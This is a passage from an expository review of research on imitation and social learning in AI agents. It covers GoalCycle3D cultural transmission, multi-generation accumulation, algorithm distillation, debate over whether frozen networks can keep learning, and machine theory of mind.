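The expert's behaviour adds no information beyond x, so an agent with a correct table acts the same way whatever the expert does. Likewise, nobody at the casino would gain by watching the woman play if each slot machine displayed its true average payout.

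This argument is about an agent that has finished learning. An agent that is still learning might save time by copying an expert, but standard tabular methods can't take advantage of this because they update only the table entries for actions the agent took itself. Other methods, such as behavioural cloning, could learn directly from the expert's actions.

The argument fails if the expert's behaviour reveals something hidden, such as the right order of the goals. It also fails if the agent uses a neural network instead of a table, since a network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. The DeepMind preprint uses a task designed with both features.

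### The GoalCycle3D task

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues published the final version of the study in 2023 as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. They turned Ndousse's game into a three-dimensional one called GoalCycle3D, with bumpy ground and obstacles to jump over or walk around. The agent senses its surroundings through a 14 by 14 grid of rays, detecting what each ray hits and how far away it is. It has to visit coloured spheres repeatedly in a particular order, in either direction. It earns a point for the first sphere and for every correct one after it, and loses a point for a wrong one.

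There are (n − 1)! different orders for going round n spheres. Two of them earn points, the right order and its reverse, so the chance of picking a rewarded order at random is

2 / (n − 1)!

This is 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six. The landscape, the positions of the spheres and their order change with each episode, so remembering a route from training doesn't help.

The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order from the start. To do well, the student has to find the bot, follow it, remember the order and carry on after the bot has gone. The student's weights stay fixed during tests, so it has to keep anything it learns from the bot in short-term memory. Earlier agents could follow an expert but could not reproduce the route later in the same episode.

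### Five ingredients

The researchers identified five ingredients that the agent needed and tested what happened without each one:

| Ingredient | How it works | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The network carries information forward from moment to moment | No points |
| Expert | A bot that knows the order visits the spheres | Agent avoids the spheres |
| Expert dropout | The bot disappears and reappears at random during an episode | Agent follows but does not remember |
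| Attention to the expert | In training, the network also has to predict where the bot is | No points |
| Automatic variation of tasks | Worlds become more varied and difficult as the agent improves | Agent hardly learns in complex worlds |

The first four tests used simple worlds with five spheres, and the last used complex ones. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

Dropout makes memory useful because the bot may vanish at any moment, and an agent that has kept track of the order can keep earning points without it. If the bot were always there, the agent could earn a full score just by following it.

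Predicting the bot's position serves the same purpose as predicting the next view did for Ndousse and colleagues. Without this prediction, the network doesn't distinguish the bot from its surroundings. The software needs the bot's true position only during training, to compare it with the prediction.

The last ingredient keeps the tasks at a useful level of difficulty. If worlds are too easy, the agent learns to do without the expert, and if they are too hard, it learns nothing. The software therefore widens or narrows the range of worlds according to how well the agent is learning from the bot. A fixed mixture of easy and hard worlds didn't work as well.

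### Measuring what passes from expert to agent

To adjust the difficulty, the software needs a measure of how much the agent gets from the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the agent's scores in three conditions:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

CT stands for *cultural transmission*, the passing of knowledge or skill from one agent to another. E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway through, and A_solo its score alone. If the expert scores 20, three simple kinds of agent would get these results:

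| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows but forgets | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Other values are harder to interpret. An agent that scores 16, 14 and 0 also gets 0.75, though it follows less well and remembers better than the second agent. An agent that never scores gets 0, the same as one that needs no help.

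In small, flat worlds with four spheres, and without the automatic increase in difficulty, CT rose and then fell during training. The agent wandered at first, then learned to follow the bot, and CT reached 0.75. As it learned to remember, CT approached 1. Finally, the agent learned to find the order by trying out the spheres, so CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. Its route was then more efficient than that of the bot, which always walked to the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough.

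The last stage matters most for general intelligence because the agent had learned a way to find things out. It can't have copied this from the bot, which always knew the order and never had to experiment. The agent learned it through reinforcement learning, but only after following the bot had brought it far enough to earn rewards. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, agents that trained without an expert never learned to experiment. However, the comparison they cite used five spheres, where a random order is right only one time in 12 instead of one in three.

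The agent never reached this last stage when the worlds kept getting harder, so the researchers' best social learner still needed someone to show it the order.

### Copying, remembering and generalising

An agent that performs well after a demonstration might have found the answer itself. Psychologists rule this out in animals by using a task with two equally good solutions and showing each animal only one. GoalCycle3D allows this kind of test because the agent can go round the spheres in either direction. An agent that ignored the demonstration would match the bot's direction about half the time. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent matched it on every circuit it completed in 1,000 trials.

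The agent could also remember what it had seen. In one test, the expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 8,100. The agent kept scoring well for several more 900-step stretches after the expert left, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps. An agent trained without dropout stopped scoring almost as soon as the expert left.

The agent also coped with many worlds outside its training range, including larger and bumpier ones. It remembered every type of route with five spheres. With six spheres, a number it had not seen in training, it remembered the simplest routes but could only follow along on complicated ones. In the 2022 experiments, it also forgot the order of the spheres when both the ground and the obstacles were more difficult than in training.

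According to the abstract, the agents imitate a human in real time. For these tests, the agent was shown recordings of a team member who knew the right order and played each task alone. With these recordings, the 2022 version reached a CT of 0.85 in flat worlds with four spheres. This is a good result for an agent that had trained only with bots, since people move differently and don't take exactly the same path twice. But all the recordings came from one person, who could not react to the agent.

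It is also unclear whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres, such as blue after red, or just retraces a path across the landscape. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the expert disappears. An agent that had learned the order would go to the new positions, while one that had learned a path would go to the old ones.

The agent also copies mistakes. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it, lost points, and kept repeating the wrong order after the bot had gone. It resembled the blind copiers in Rogers's model, who cannot tell when a method has stopped working. The agent had trained only with reliable experts, so it had no reason to learn when not to copy them. In the 2022 tests, however, it could still work out and remember the right path when up to 30% of the bot's movements were random.

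The researchers expect training with a mixture of good and bad experts to make the agent more selective. An experiment with a simpler game supports this. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) trained an agent only to maximise payoffs in a group searching for good solutions. It learned to copy neighbours that were doing well and to balance copying with searching on its own. But it could see how well its neighbours were doing, which a newcomer often can't.

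### Building on earlier generations

In GoalCycle3D, knowledge passes only once, from an expert to a student. Human knowledge has grown because students improve on what they learn and then teach others. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to reproduce this *cultural accumulation* in artificial agents. It counts the attempt as a success only if the last of several generations does better than a single agent with as much experience as all of them combined.

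One task was to guess a hidden sequence of digits. An agent gained a point for each correct digit. If it made a mistake, it lost a point and the attempt ended. Suppose the first agent works out six digits before its time runs out. A second agent can learn those six by watching, and spend its own attempts working out the rest.

In the first version of the experiment, the agents' weights stayed fixed and each generation relied on *in-context learning*, which means improving within a run by using information in the input. Each agent attempted the sequence four times. Its chance of seeing the previous generation at any moment was 100% in the first attempt, 67% in the second, 33% in the third and zero in the fourth. The next generation then watched the agent repeat its fourth attempt.

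To prepare for this, the agents trained with an "oracle" that knew the sequence but sometimes made mistakes. When the oracle was too accurate, they relied on it too much and did worse in later tests. When it was too unreliable, they never learned to make use of others. With a moderately reliable oracle, later generations did better than both the oracle and single agents with the same total experience. The same method worked for finding a sequence of goals on a small grid and for planning a short route between six cities.

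Unlike the agents that learned over a single lifetime, the accumulating agents had trained with an oracle, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the generations. The second version of the experiment had no oracle. Each generation started with random weights and trained alongside the previous one. On the digit task, the second generation already did better than an agent that had trained alone for five lifetimes. The lone agent had settled too early on a mediocre policy, and resetting part of its network also helped it. Some of the benefit of generations may therefore come from starting afresh, although combining resetting with accumulation worked best.

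When the agents had to plan a route between 24 cities, they improved little after two generations. They also needed outside help on the goal task, where the researchers chose the best agent of each generation for the next generation to watch. On the digit task, the agents could watch the whole previous generation.

Cook and colleagues' agents accumulated knowledge about particular sequences and routes, but later generations were no better at learning than earlier ones. In the first version every generation had the same weights, and in the second every generation started afresh with the same training method. A population that accumulated general intelligence would also have to pass on improvements in learning. Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, also found that a population of very simple communicating networks could build up better and better descriptions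 of its surroundings, but this too is an improvement in what the networks know rather than in how well they learn.

### Groups of language models

More recent experiments use language models, which start out with a great deal of human knowledge and can explain things to one another. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had four small models learn from one another's solutions to reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics. They worked in rounds:

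1. Each model tried to solve a set of new problems.
2. The others checked every solution, and kept it only if all of them accepted it.
3. The models ranked the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and put the best in a shared collection.
4. Every model trained on this collection.

The models' average scores on four standard tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. The models beat the best method in which a model learns alone by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

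The benefit depended on the checking. The four models averaged about 41.5% at the start and 54.8% after the full procedure, but only 37.8% when the other models didn't check the solutions. Learning from unchecked solutions therefore made them worse, whereas unchecked copying in Rogers's model only failed to help.

The accepted solutions included the reasoning behind each answer, but the models never trained on the attempts that the others had rejected, so the experiment is closer to sharing a textbook than to watching a colleague work. The training step is ordinary cloning on carefully selected examples. The problems also had definite answers, which makes mistakes easier to catch than in political advice, for example.

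Two other experiments examined how a shared culture grows. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents lived in a simulated world where they could leave written objects for others to find. They extended one another's creations and set up rules and institutions under certain conditions, which included environmental pressure, limits on what each agent could process, and objects that they could share. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped developing. The agents in *GlossoGen* (2026) invented languages and passed some of them on to newcomers, including agents that could not have invented such a language alone. The researchers conclude that current language models already have the foundations for cumulative cultural evolution. Passing on a language is a necessary part of that, but it doesn't show that improvements would keep building up over many generations.

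### Does this lead to general intelligence?

Bhoopchand and colleagues say their work opens the way for cultural evolution to help produce artificial general intelligence. The best evidence for this is that their agent learned *how* to learn from a demonstrator. It could do this in new worlds and with a person's recorded movements, without any change to its weights. If an agent could learn any skill people showed it in this way, it would be capable of a large part of general-purpose learning.

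So far, however, the agent has learned only to visit spheres in the right order. When the test begins, it can already walk, jump and recognise a sphere, and it can see the layout for itself. It mainly needs the expert to show it the order, which is one of 12 possibilities with five spheres and one of 60 with six. Someone learning to tie a knot or speak Portuguese has to learn far more from a teacher, and much of it is unlike anything they have met before.

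Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that similar methods could work for other tasks that involve repeating a sequence of choices, such as cooking. But they also list their method's assumptions, including that the task needs no fine movements and that every action can be reversed. Cooking violates both, since a cook has to handle a knife and can't undo burning the food. They accept that their method would not be sufficient in general.

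Another obstacle is supplying experts for the agent to learn from. The agent learned without human data because programmers could write a bot that knew the answer to every training task, but nobody can write such a bot for plumbing or medical research. People could demonstrate these skills, but even in simple worlds the agent needed about 100 hours of training before it began to learn from others. The researchers used recordings of people in their tests because playing live with the agent throughout training would have taken too long.

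They hope that generations of agents could eventually replace the scripted experts, with each generation teaching the next. Cook and colleagues' second experiment shows that such teaching can start from random behaviour, at least on small tasks with frequent rewards. It is harder to see how it would start on tasks where a beginner almost never succeeds, since the first generation would have nothing useful to demonstrate.

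A more direct test of generality would be to train an agent to learn from others in one kind of task and then give it a demonstration in another. For example, an agent that had learned to follow experts around spheres could watch somebody stack blocks or sort objects by weight. Ndousse and colleagues came closest to this when they took agents trained to visit goals in a particular order and put them in a maze they had to find their way through. But an agent could succeed at both tasks by following the expert.

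## Can an observer learn how to learn?

An observer that picked up how the gambler learns, and not just which machine she chose, could use her method on new machines. Several research groups have trained networks to learn new tasks this way, often from records of other agents. The networks improve with practice on small tasks they have never seen, without changing their weights. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to learning how to learn and how far it could go.

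### Records of agents that improve

Recordings of experts contain no trial and error. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, suggest that this is why networks trained on them do not improve by trial and error either. Their remedy, *algorithm distillation*, is ordinary cloning with demonstrators that are still learning:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm starts a task knowing nothing and practises until it does the task about as well as possible. The researchers save everything it sees, does and earns on the way. They repeat this with a fresh agent for each of many tasks.
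2. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trains to predict each action in these histories from what came before. Its input has to cover several attempts at the task, so that it shows improvement from one attempt to the next.
3. The researchers freeze the transformer's weights and give it a new task with an empty history. It acts, adds the result to its history, and uses that history to choose its next action.

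Step 2 uses the usual cloning formula, but the situation now includes the agent's earlier attempts. Suppose an agent has just found a reward in one corner of a room and will now go there slightly more often. To predict this change, the network has to infer what the agent has been doing and how the latest result will change that behavior. When the network acts on its own predictions, it should improve as the agent did.

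The first test had ten slot machines and 100 pulls, and the demonstrator used the upper confidence bound rule described earlier. The rewards were in odd-numbered machines 95% of the time during training, and in even-numbered ones 95% of the time during the test. The distilled network did nearly as well as the rule, which it could not have done if it had only learned to favour odd numbers. A rival network that had learned to learn through reinforcement learning coped only with the pattern from training.

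In the other tasks, the agent had to find something invisible. In the simplest, it walked around a dark room of 9 by 9 squares and had 20 steps per attempt to find a goal. A harder version had 17 by 17 squares and gave a reward only once per attempt. In another task, the agent had to find a key and then a door, with 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible combinations of positions. In the last, the agent saw a three-dimensional water maze as an image and had to find a hidden platform.

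The transformer got better with practice in all four. An identical transformer trained only on expert recordings did not in most of them. As in Zisselman and colleagues' mazes, an expert that already knows the goal's location never shows how to search for it.

Success depended on how many tasks the transformer had trained on. On the key-and-door task, transformers trained on 18 or fewer combinations did not improve on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best.

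The input also had to cover two to four attempts for the best results. During a test, the transformer drops the oldest part of its history as new steps come in, so after 1,000 attempts it can use only information from the last few. That is enough to keep track of a key, but not to learn a language such as Portuguese, which requires remembering more than the last four lessons.

### Longer memories and more kinds of task

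Laskin and colleagues used short tasks because the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the length of its input. Leaving some attempts out of the training histories shortens the input. According to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), leaving out too many makes the agent's learning unstable, while leaving out too few requires more computation and can slow the learning down. The paper uses Mamba, a type of network that handles long inputs with less computation. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) instead compresses the older history into a memory of fixed size. This approach generally matches or beats the original method with much shorter inputs.

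More memory alone does not prepare an agent for unfamiliar tasks. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents averaged 0.90 to 0.96, out of a maximum of 1, on new grid puzzles of three types, but they had trained on other puzzles of the same types. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to extend algorithm distillation to several domains generalised only to a limited extent. The team had more success with a *decision-pretrained transformer*, which learns to predict the best action in a task from a record of someone's experience with it. After training on hundreds of tasks, their agent made clear gains on tasks it had not trained on. The records don't need to show anyone improving, because the training data supply the best action as the answer.

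For algorithm distillation, however, it does seem to matter that the demonstrator is really learning. Some researchers save effort by faking the histories. They add a lot of random noise to an expert's actions and gradually reduce it, so that the expert looks like a beginner improving. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this in a dark room where some behaviour was penalised. The resulting agent failed in conditions outside its training range, which the paper attributes to the lack of true learning in the histories. A noisy expert never changes its behaviour in response to what it finds, so its history contains no learning method to copy. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that agents improve faster in tests if the demonstrators in their training histories improved faster. Both findings suggest that the network picks up something about how its demonstrators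 learn, as well as what they end up doing.

### From memorising to learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found that a transformer can go from memorising to learning if it is trained on enough different tasks. They started with a standard set of handwritten digits. To create each task, they scrambled the pixels of every picture with one random formula and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labelled 7. The transformer saw a series of scrambled pictures with their labels, then had to predict the label of the next one.

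Its behaviour depended on the number of tasks in training:

- With few tasks, it memorised them all. It did as well on the first picture of a series as on the last, and could not do new tasks.
- With more tasks, it used the first few pictures to recognise which task it was facing. It improved during a series, but only on tasks it had trained on.
- With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on new ones, including tasks made from pictures of clothing.

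The next table compares this transformer with a network that learned each new task in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights after every example. Each had seen 99 examples and had to label the hundredth. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy.

| Pictures in the test | Transformer with fixed weights | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (same collection as in training) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
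| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of objects and animals | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer beat ordinary training on every collection, although it learned very little about the photographs. Its score on the photographs rose to about 45% when another network first converted them into more useful features.

Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of a network's working memory was a better predictor of its ability to learn than the number of its weights. They also found that a network could seem unable to learn to learn for a long time during training. In one case, the error barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply.

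This transformer was trained on examples with the right answers, without any records of others learning. It had to learn how to learn because it could not memorise so many tasks. Records of other learners are therefore not essential, and a large variety of tasks may matter more. But the variety here was limited, since every task involved sorting pictures of one size into ten groups. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet work for inputs and outputs of every size. They also point out that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples, far more than would fit in the transformer's input.

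### Learning to experiment

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn how to experiment from an expert's experiments. The simulated world had five quantities, A to E, some of which affected others, and the connections changed every time. The expert first altered each quantity in turn to see what else changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and made the change that would best achieve it. The agent learned from records of the expert by ordinary cloning.

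D never affected E in these records, even indirectly, but E depended mostly on D in the tests. An agent that had only learned facts about the five quantities would have left D alone. This one tried each quantity, discovered D's effect and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E so far.

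The agent could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten quantities, a cue showed which five mattered. The agent learned to test each of those five once and ignore the rest, even when that combination of five was not in its training records.

In a harder world, the agent saw pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking up the odd one out, but only one of the three features counted, and it had to find out which. It could use a magic wand to change an object, for example by making it the only square, and then test whether picking up that object earned the reward. The agent learned to do this from records and could handle new combinations of features. It learned much better when it also had to predict explanations such as "the latent feature is shape".

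Lampinen and colleagues gave a written version of this task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could then solve a case where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These experiments are the best evidence that an agent can learn how to find things out by observation alone. They work because the expert starts each round knowing no more than the agent, unlike the expert in the example of the prize and the frog, so its records show the whole process of finding the answer.

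The process was very simple, though. The agent copied a routine for experimenting and learned to interpret the results, but did not have to design a better experiment. Lampinen and colleagues note that real causal systems are often much larger and can contain loops. They also expect agents that act during training to learn more robust strategies than agents that only observe.

### Can a frozen network keep learning?

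In these tests, the agents had to discover a handful of connections or the position of a key. Steven Byrnes argued in a 2026 online post that imitation cannot go much further. He is concerned with *continual learning*, which means lasting growth of knowledge and skill throughout a system's use. His argument has four premises:

- A real learning algorithm changes its weights as it goes, and over millions of steps it builds new knowledge on top of old. Byrnes counts the human brain as an example.
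- An imitator's weights stay fixed once its training is over. From then on, only its *activations* change, which are the temporary values that a network computes from its input.
- To imitate a learner over a long period, the imitator would therefore have to reproduce in its activations what the learner does by changing its weights.
- No practical network can do this over millions of steps. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would know by then is to run it.

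He concludes that an imitator can copy what a learner knows at a given moment, and perhaps a little of the learning that follows, but not open-ended learning. He makes an exception for an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff's method.

Byrnes's main example is Breakout, an Atari game. Suppose a transformer watches a learning program play a million steps, starting with random moves and gradually improving. The transformer's designers then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played better than anything it had seen, and quite differently. He thinks it would fail even if all ten million moves fitted in its input.

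His other example is a language model whose training text contained no linear algebra, or anything that depends on it. Its users give it several linear algebra textbooks as input and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because the subject consists of many concepts that make sense only in terms of one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who does not understand matrices, and the model would have to work out all these concepts afresh each time it produced a word. A human student also finds the first chapter baffling, but her brain changes over weeks of study, so she can build on that chapter when she reaches the next.

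Nobody had carried out this test when Byrnes proposed it. A related benchmark, CL-bench, measures how well language models learn from material in their input. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) used several models as teachers, and the strongest, Kimi K3, got 27.0% right. The best student trained on a teacher's answers reached 22.8%, slightly less than its teacher's 23.9%. These low scores fit Byrnes's prediction, but we cannot tell from them whether the models failed to understand new ideas or understood them and made other mistakes.

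### Notes, stored activations and longer practice

Several commenters objected to the fourth premise. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive reasoning steps it can take before it produces a word, but it can then read that word and continue. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words could take up to a million successive steps. It could also write itself notes, such as where to look first the next time it encounters a certain kind of bug.

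Byrnes replied that the notes would just make the textbook longer. The model would have to make sense of them from scratch for every new word, with the same weights as before. A student's notes are useful to her because she has changed since she opened the book. If she could send them back to her first day with the book, he argued, they would not save her much work.

One commenter answered that the model does not start entirely from scratch. A transformer stores the activations it computes for each word and uses them to process later ones. If these activations come to encode what a matrix is, they could affect everything the model writes afterwards, much as a change to its weights would.

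However, each layer can use only what the layers below it computed for earlier words. If an insight first appears in layer 90, the lower layers cannot use it for the next word unless the model writes it down. Each word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so writing passes little information back to the lower layers at a time. The commenter accepted this limit but thought that a capable model could write explanations that its lower layers could quickly use. Byrnes doubts that any explanation of eigenvectors could be good enough for that.

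Another suggestion was that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such explanations, notice when it had not understood one, and try another. Longer practice tasks would reward the model more for learning something early and using it later. Byrnes thinks his argument rules this out too, because the weights would still be frozen after training. Even if the suggestion is right, the ability to learn would come from reinforcement learning, not from observing anyone.

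Some commenters blamed the transformer rather than imitation. Another kind of network could carry a very large memory forward and rewrite it at every step. Its fixed weights would then need to contain only a rule for learning, and the memory would hold what it had learned. Kirsch and colleagues' finding about working memory gives this idea some support. One commenter also reported training a small network of this kind to imitate the upper confidence bound rule for 50 pulls on a few slot machines, after which it kept learning successfully up to the hundredth pull. That task is much simpler than reproducing a brain. Byrnes agrees that a network with a large enough memory could do this in principle, but he does not believe that training would find such a solution for a powerful learning algorithm, or that it would be practical to run.

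Another commenter wondered whether the same argument would once have ruled out what language models already do. A programmer who spends eight hours on an unfamiliar project has to learn something about it, and models can now do many tasks of that length. Byrnes replied that a model trained on billions of lines of code can do this by recombining what it already knows, without learning anything new. It is hard to settle who is right without knowing what was in the training data. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) also notes that the overlap between a model's training data and its test is often hard to measure.

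### If the weights can change

Engineers could avoid these problems by letting a system change its weights while in use. Byrnes expects somebody to get this working eventually. But he says the system's continual learning would then come from the code that updates its weights, not from imitation.

This is a fair point about where the ability comes from, but a system with a general rule for updating its weights could still learn most of its knowledge from others, along with habits such as testing one thing at a time. Heyes gives a similar account of how people acquire their ways of thinking. In a separate discussion, Byrnes also accepted that imitation could in principle identify a demonstrator's learning algorithm, if someone had already written down a family of algorithms that included it.

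In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues that large pretrained models suffer much less from an old worry about neural networks, that they would lose earlier skills whenever they trained on something new. Their main weakness, in his view, is that they don't build on earlier learning well enough. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, but a language model may not learn a new field as efficiently as its vast training would suggest. It may learn a new task well from its input, but there is no general method for making that knowledge last.

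As a partial remedy, a model can train itself to respond without its notes as it would have responded with them. It is then imitating a better-informed version of itself, so the line between imitation and continual learning is less sharp than it seems. Byrnes counts this as real continual learning, but does not expect a closed group of language models to develop useful new concepts this way. Lampinen is more hopeful. He thinks notes, retrieval and retraining might together be enough, though future systems may have to abandon the sharp division between fixed weights and temporary input. He adds that AI may not need continual learning for every purpose, since language models recently appear to have produced new mathematical insights without it.

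### Do the students ever beat their teachers?

Byrnes also thinks the experiments on algorithm distillation show much less than their authors claim. After reading three papers from this field, he complained that researchers fail to distinguish between learning things from a teacher and learning from a teacher how to learn. Suppose you watch a friend spend an hour finding an enemy's weak spot in a video game, and you then beat the same enemy on your second try. You have learned how to beat that enemy, but you are no better at working out how to beat the next one. According to Byrnes, distilled agents likewise do only what they have seen their teachers do, and never go on to discover something better.

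Laskin and colleagues' results partly support him. Their agent needed less practice than its teachers but ended with slightly lower scores. The teachers had practised until they found roughly the best possible policy, so it was almost impossible for the agent to outscore them.

The agent's speed is also weaker evidence than it seems. In one experiment, the researchers removed nine of every ten attempts from the teachers' histories, and the agent then learned much faster than the teachers had. It cannot have been reproducing the teachers' learning step by step, because most of the experience that drove that learning was missing. It presumably knew a good deal about what the tasks had in common, and it had little left to find out, since identifying one of 6,561 combinations of key and door takes less than 13 bits of information.

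But the agent can improve on the behaviour in its input, so Byrnes's charge goes too far if it means that the agent never does. Laskin and colleagues filled the agent's input with a teacher's attempts at a new task in the dark room, which ranged from nearly random to nearly expert. In each case the agent improved on these attempts until it was close to the best possible score. The transformer trained on experts mostly stayed at the level of the attempts it was given. Unlike the person who had watched a friend find the weak spot, the distilled agent had not been shown where the goal was.

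A commenter offered another agent as a counterexample because it scored higher than its teacher throughout the 31 attempts shown in a graph. Byrnes suspected that the teacher had kept improving after those attempts, and that the agent had trained on the later ones too. The commenter agreed that the graph therefore didn't show whether the agent was a counterexample.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the opposite view to Byrnes. It argues that if an agent with fixed weights gets better at a new task as its history grows, the only plausible explanation is that the network carries out some form of reinforcement learning as it runs. This may well be true in a narrow sense. An agent that searches a dark room and returns to wherever it found a reward has learned a method, but that method may work only in dark rooms. The evidence so far does not show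 an agent using such a method to go beyond the best strategies in its training histories.

### Telling a skill from a way of learning

Byrnes proposed a test that could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would record teachers only in the early stages of learning, train a student on those records, and then let it practise in the same environment. Suppose the teachers would eventually score 100, but the records stop when they reach 40. The student should level off at around 40 if it had copied only their skills, but continue towards 100 if it had acquired their way of learning.

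A score above 40 alone would not show that the student had learned how to learn. Beginners make many random mistakes, and a student might do better just by making fewer of them. The researchers would also have to look for strategies that appear nowhere in the records. They could train a second student on the same attempts in shuffled order, so that its data contained the same skills but no steady improvement. If the first student got much further, it would probably have learned something from the way its teachers progressed. A failure would mean little unless the students had trained on thousands of tasks and for long enough, because Kirsch and colleagues' transformer began to learn so suddenly.

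Researchers could then test how general the method was by changing the type of task. For example, a student that had watched agents search dark rooms might have to learn to play slot machines. Kirsch and colleagues did something similar when they switched from digits to clothing, but both tasks involved labelling pictures.

Neither test would show whether a frozen network could keep learning for years. The linear algebra experiment comes closer, but it needs to compare two copies of the model, one that has the textbooks only as input and another that also updates its weights as it studies them. If the second copy succeeded and the first failed, Byrnes would have strong evidence that frozen weights are the obstacle. If both failed, the cause might be something else, such as how the second copy updated its weights.

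## Can a system trained only to predict others surpass them?

An observer might outdo its demonstrators just by doing what they do more reliably, without having learned how to learn. Training that rewards only accurate prediction also rewards predicting mistakes, so if a chess player is about to blunder, the right prediction is the blunder. But to predict people well, a system may have to learn a great deal about them and about the game, and its designers can sometimes use this knowledge to get better moves than the players made.

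### What an observer needs to know about an agent

Suppose the woman at the slot machines goes to buy a coffee, and the staff swap her two machines while she is away. An observer who saw the swap has to take into account that she did not see it in order to predict which machine she will play next. She will go back to the right-hand side, where the worse machine now stands. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others want and believe *theory of mind*. They often test it in children with a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room.

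Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tested whether a network could learn to make such predictions from behaviour alone. Their network had three parts:

- One part turned records of an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers that described its character.
- Another summarised what the agent had done so far in the current episode.
- The last used both summaries to predict the agent's next move and which object it would end up taking.

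The agents were programs that moved around small grids with walls and coloured objects. Some could not see the grid, some saw a five-by-five area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network trained on records of 120 agents and then predicted the behaviour of 120 others. It inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour and, if the agent could see, which object it preferred. It also separated the agents without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers had not known about.

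In the false-belief test, an agent had to visit a target before going to its favourite object, and the objects sometimes swapped places when it reached the target. An agent that saw the swap was much less likely to head for the old location, but one that was too far away to see it still went there. The network was given a view of the whole grid, yet it predicted both reactions, although it tended to overestimate the effect of distant swaps. Its predictions followed the same pattern even when its training records contained no swaps, so it had apparently learned from ordinary behaviour that agents act on what they have seen.

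A network does not always learn this. Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, had a network look at a picture of a robot from above and produce a picture of the path it would take. For four simple programmed behaviours, the predicted path ended in the right place 98.5% of the time, leaving out about 7% of cases that the scoring software could not judge. The researchers then programmed the robot to go to the nearest green circle it could see. A red obstacle sometimes hid the nearest circle from the robot, but never from the network:

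| Training scenes | Success when the robot saw the nearest circle | Success when the obstacle hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest circle always visible | 97.3% | 56.8% |
| Half visible, half hidden | 98.2% | 100% |

"Go to the nearest circle" and "go to the nearest circle you can see" fit the scenes in the top row equally well, so nothing in those scenes favored the correct rule. The imitator that learned to brake when it saw the brake light had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues call their experiment a false-belief test, but the robot was only unaware of the hidden circle.

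These were tiny worlds, and the observers could see everything in them. Language models face a far wider range of people and situations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that researchers had got mixed results when they gave the models false-belief tests with various prompts.

There is clearer evidence that a model trained on text can infer how skilled a person is. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model to predict the next character in written records of 16 million chess games. The records contained only the moves. Karvonen then trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a fact from a network's activations. One set of probes identified what stood on each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy. Another distinguished players rated above 2050 from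 those below 1550 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an identical network with random weights.

A probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Karvonen therefore changed the activations directly, pushing them towards the pattern typical of strong players' games or away from it. He tested the effect against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program:

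| Start of the game | Unchanged | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% wins | 72.3% | 11.9% |
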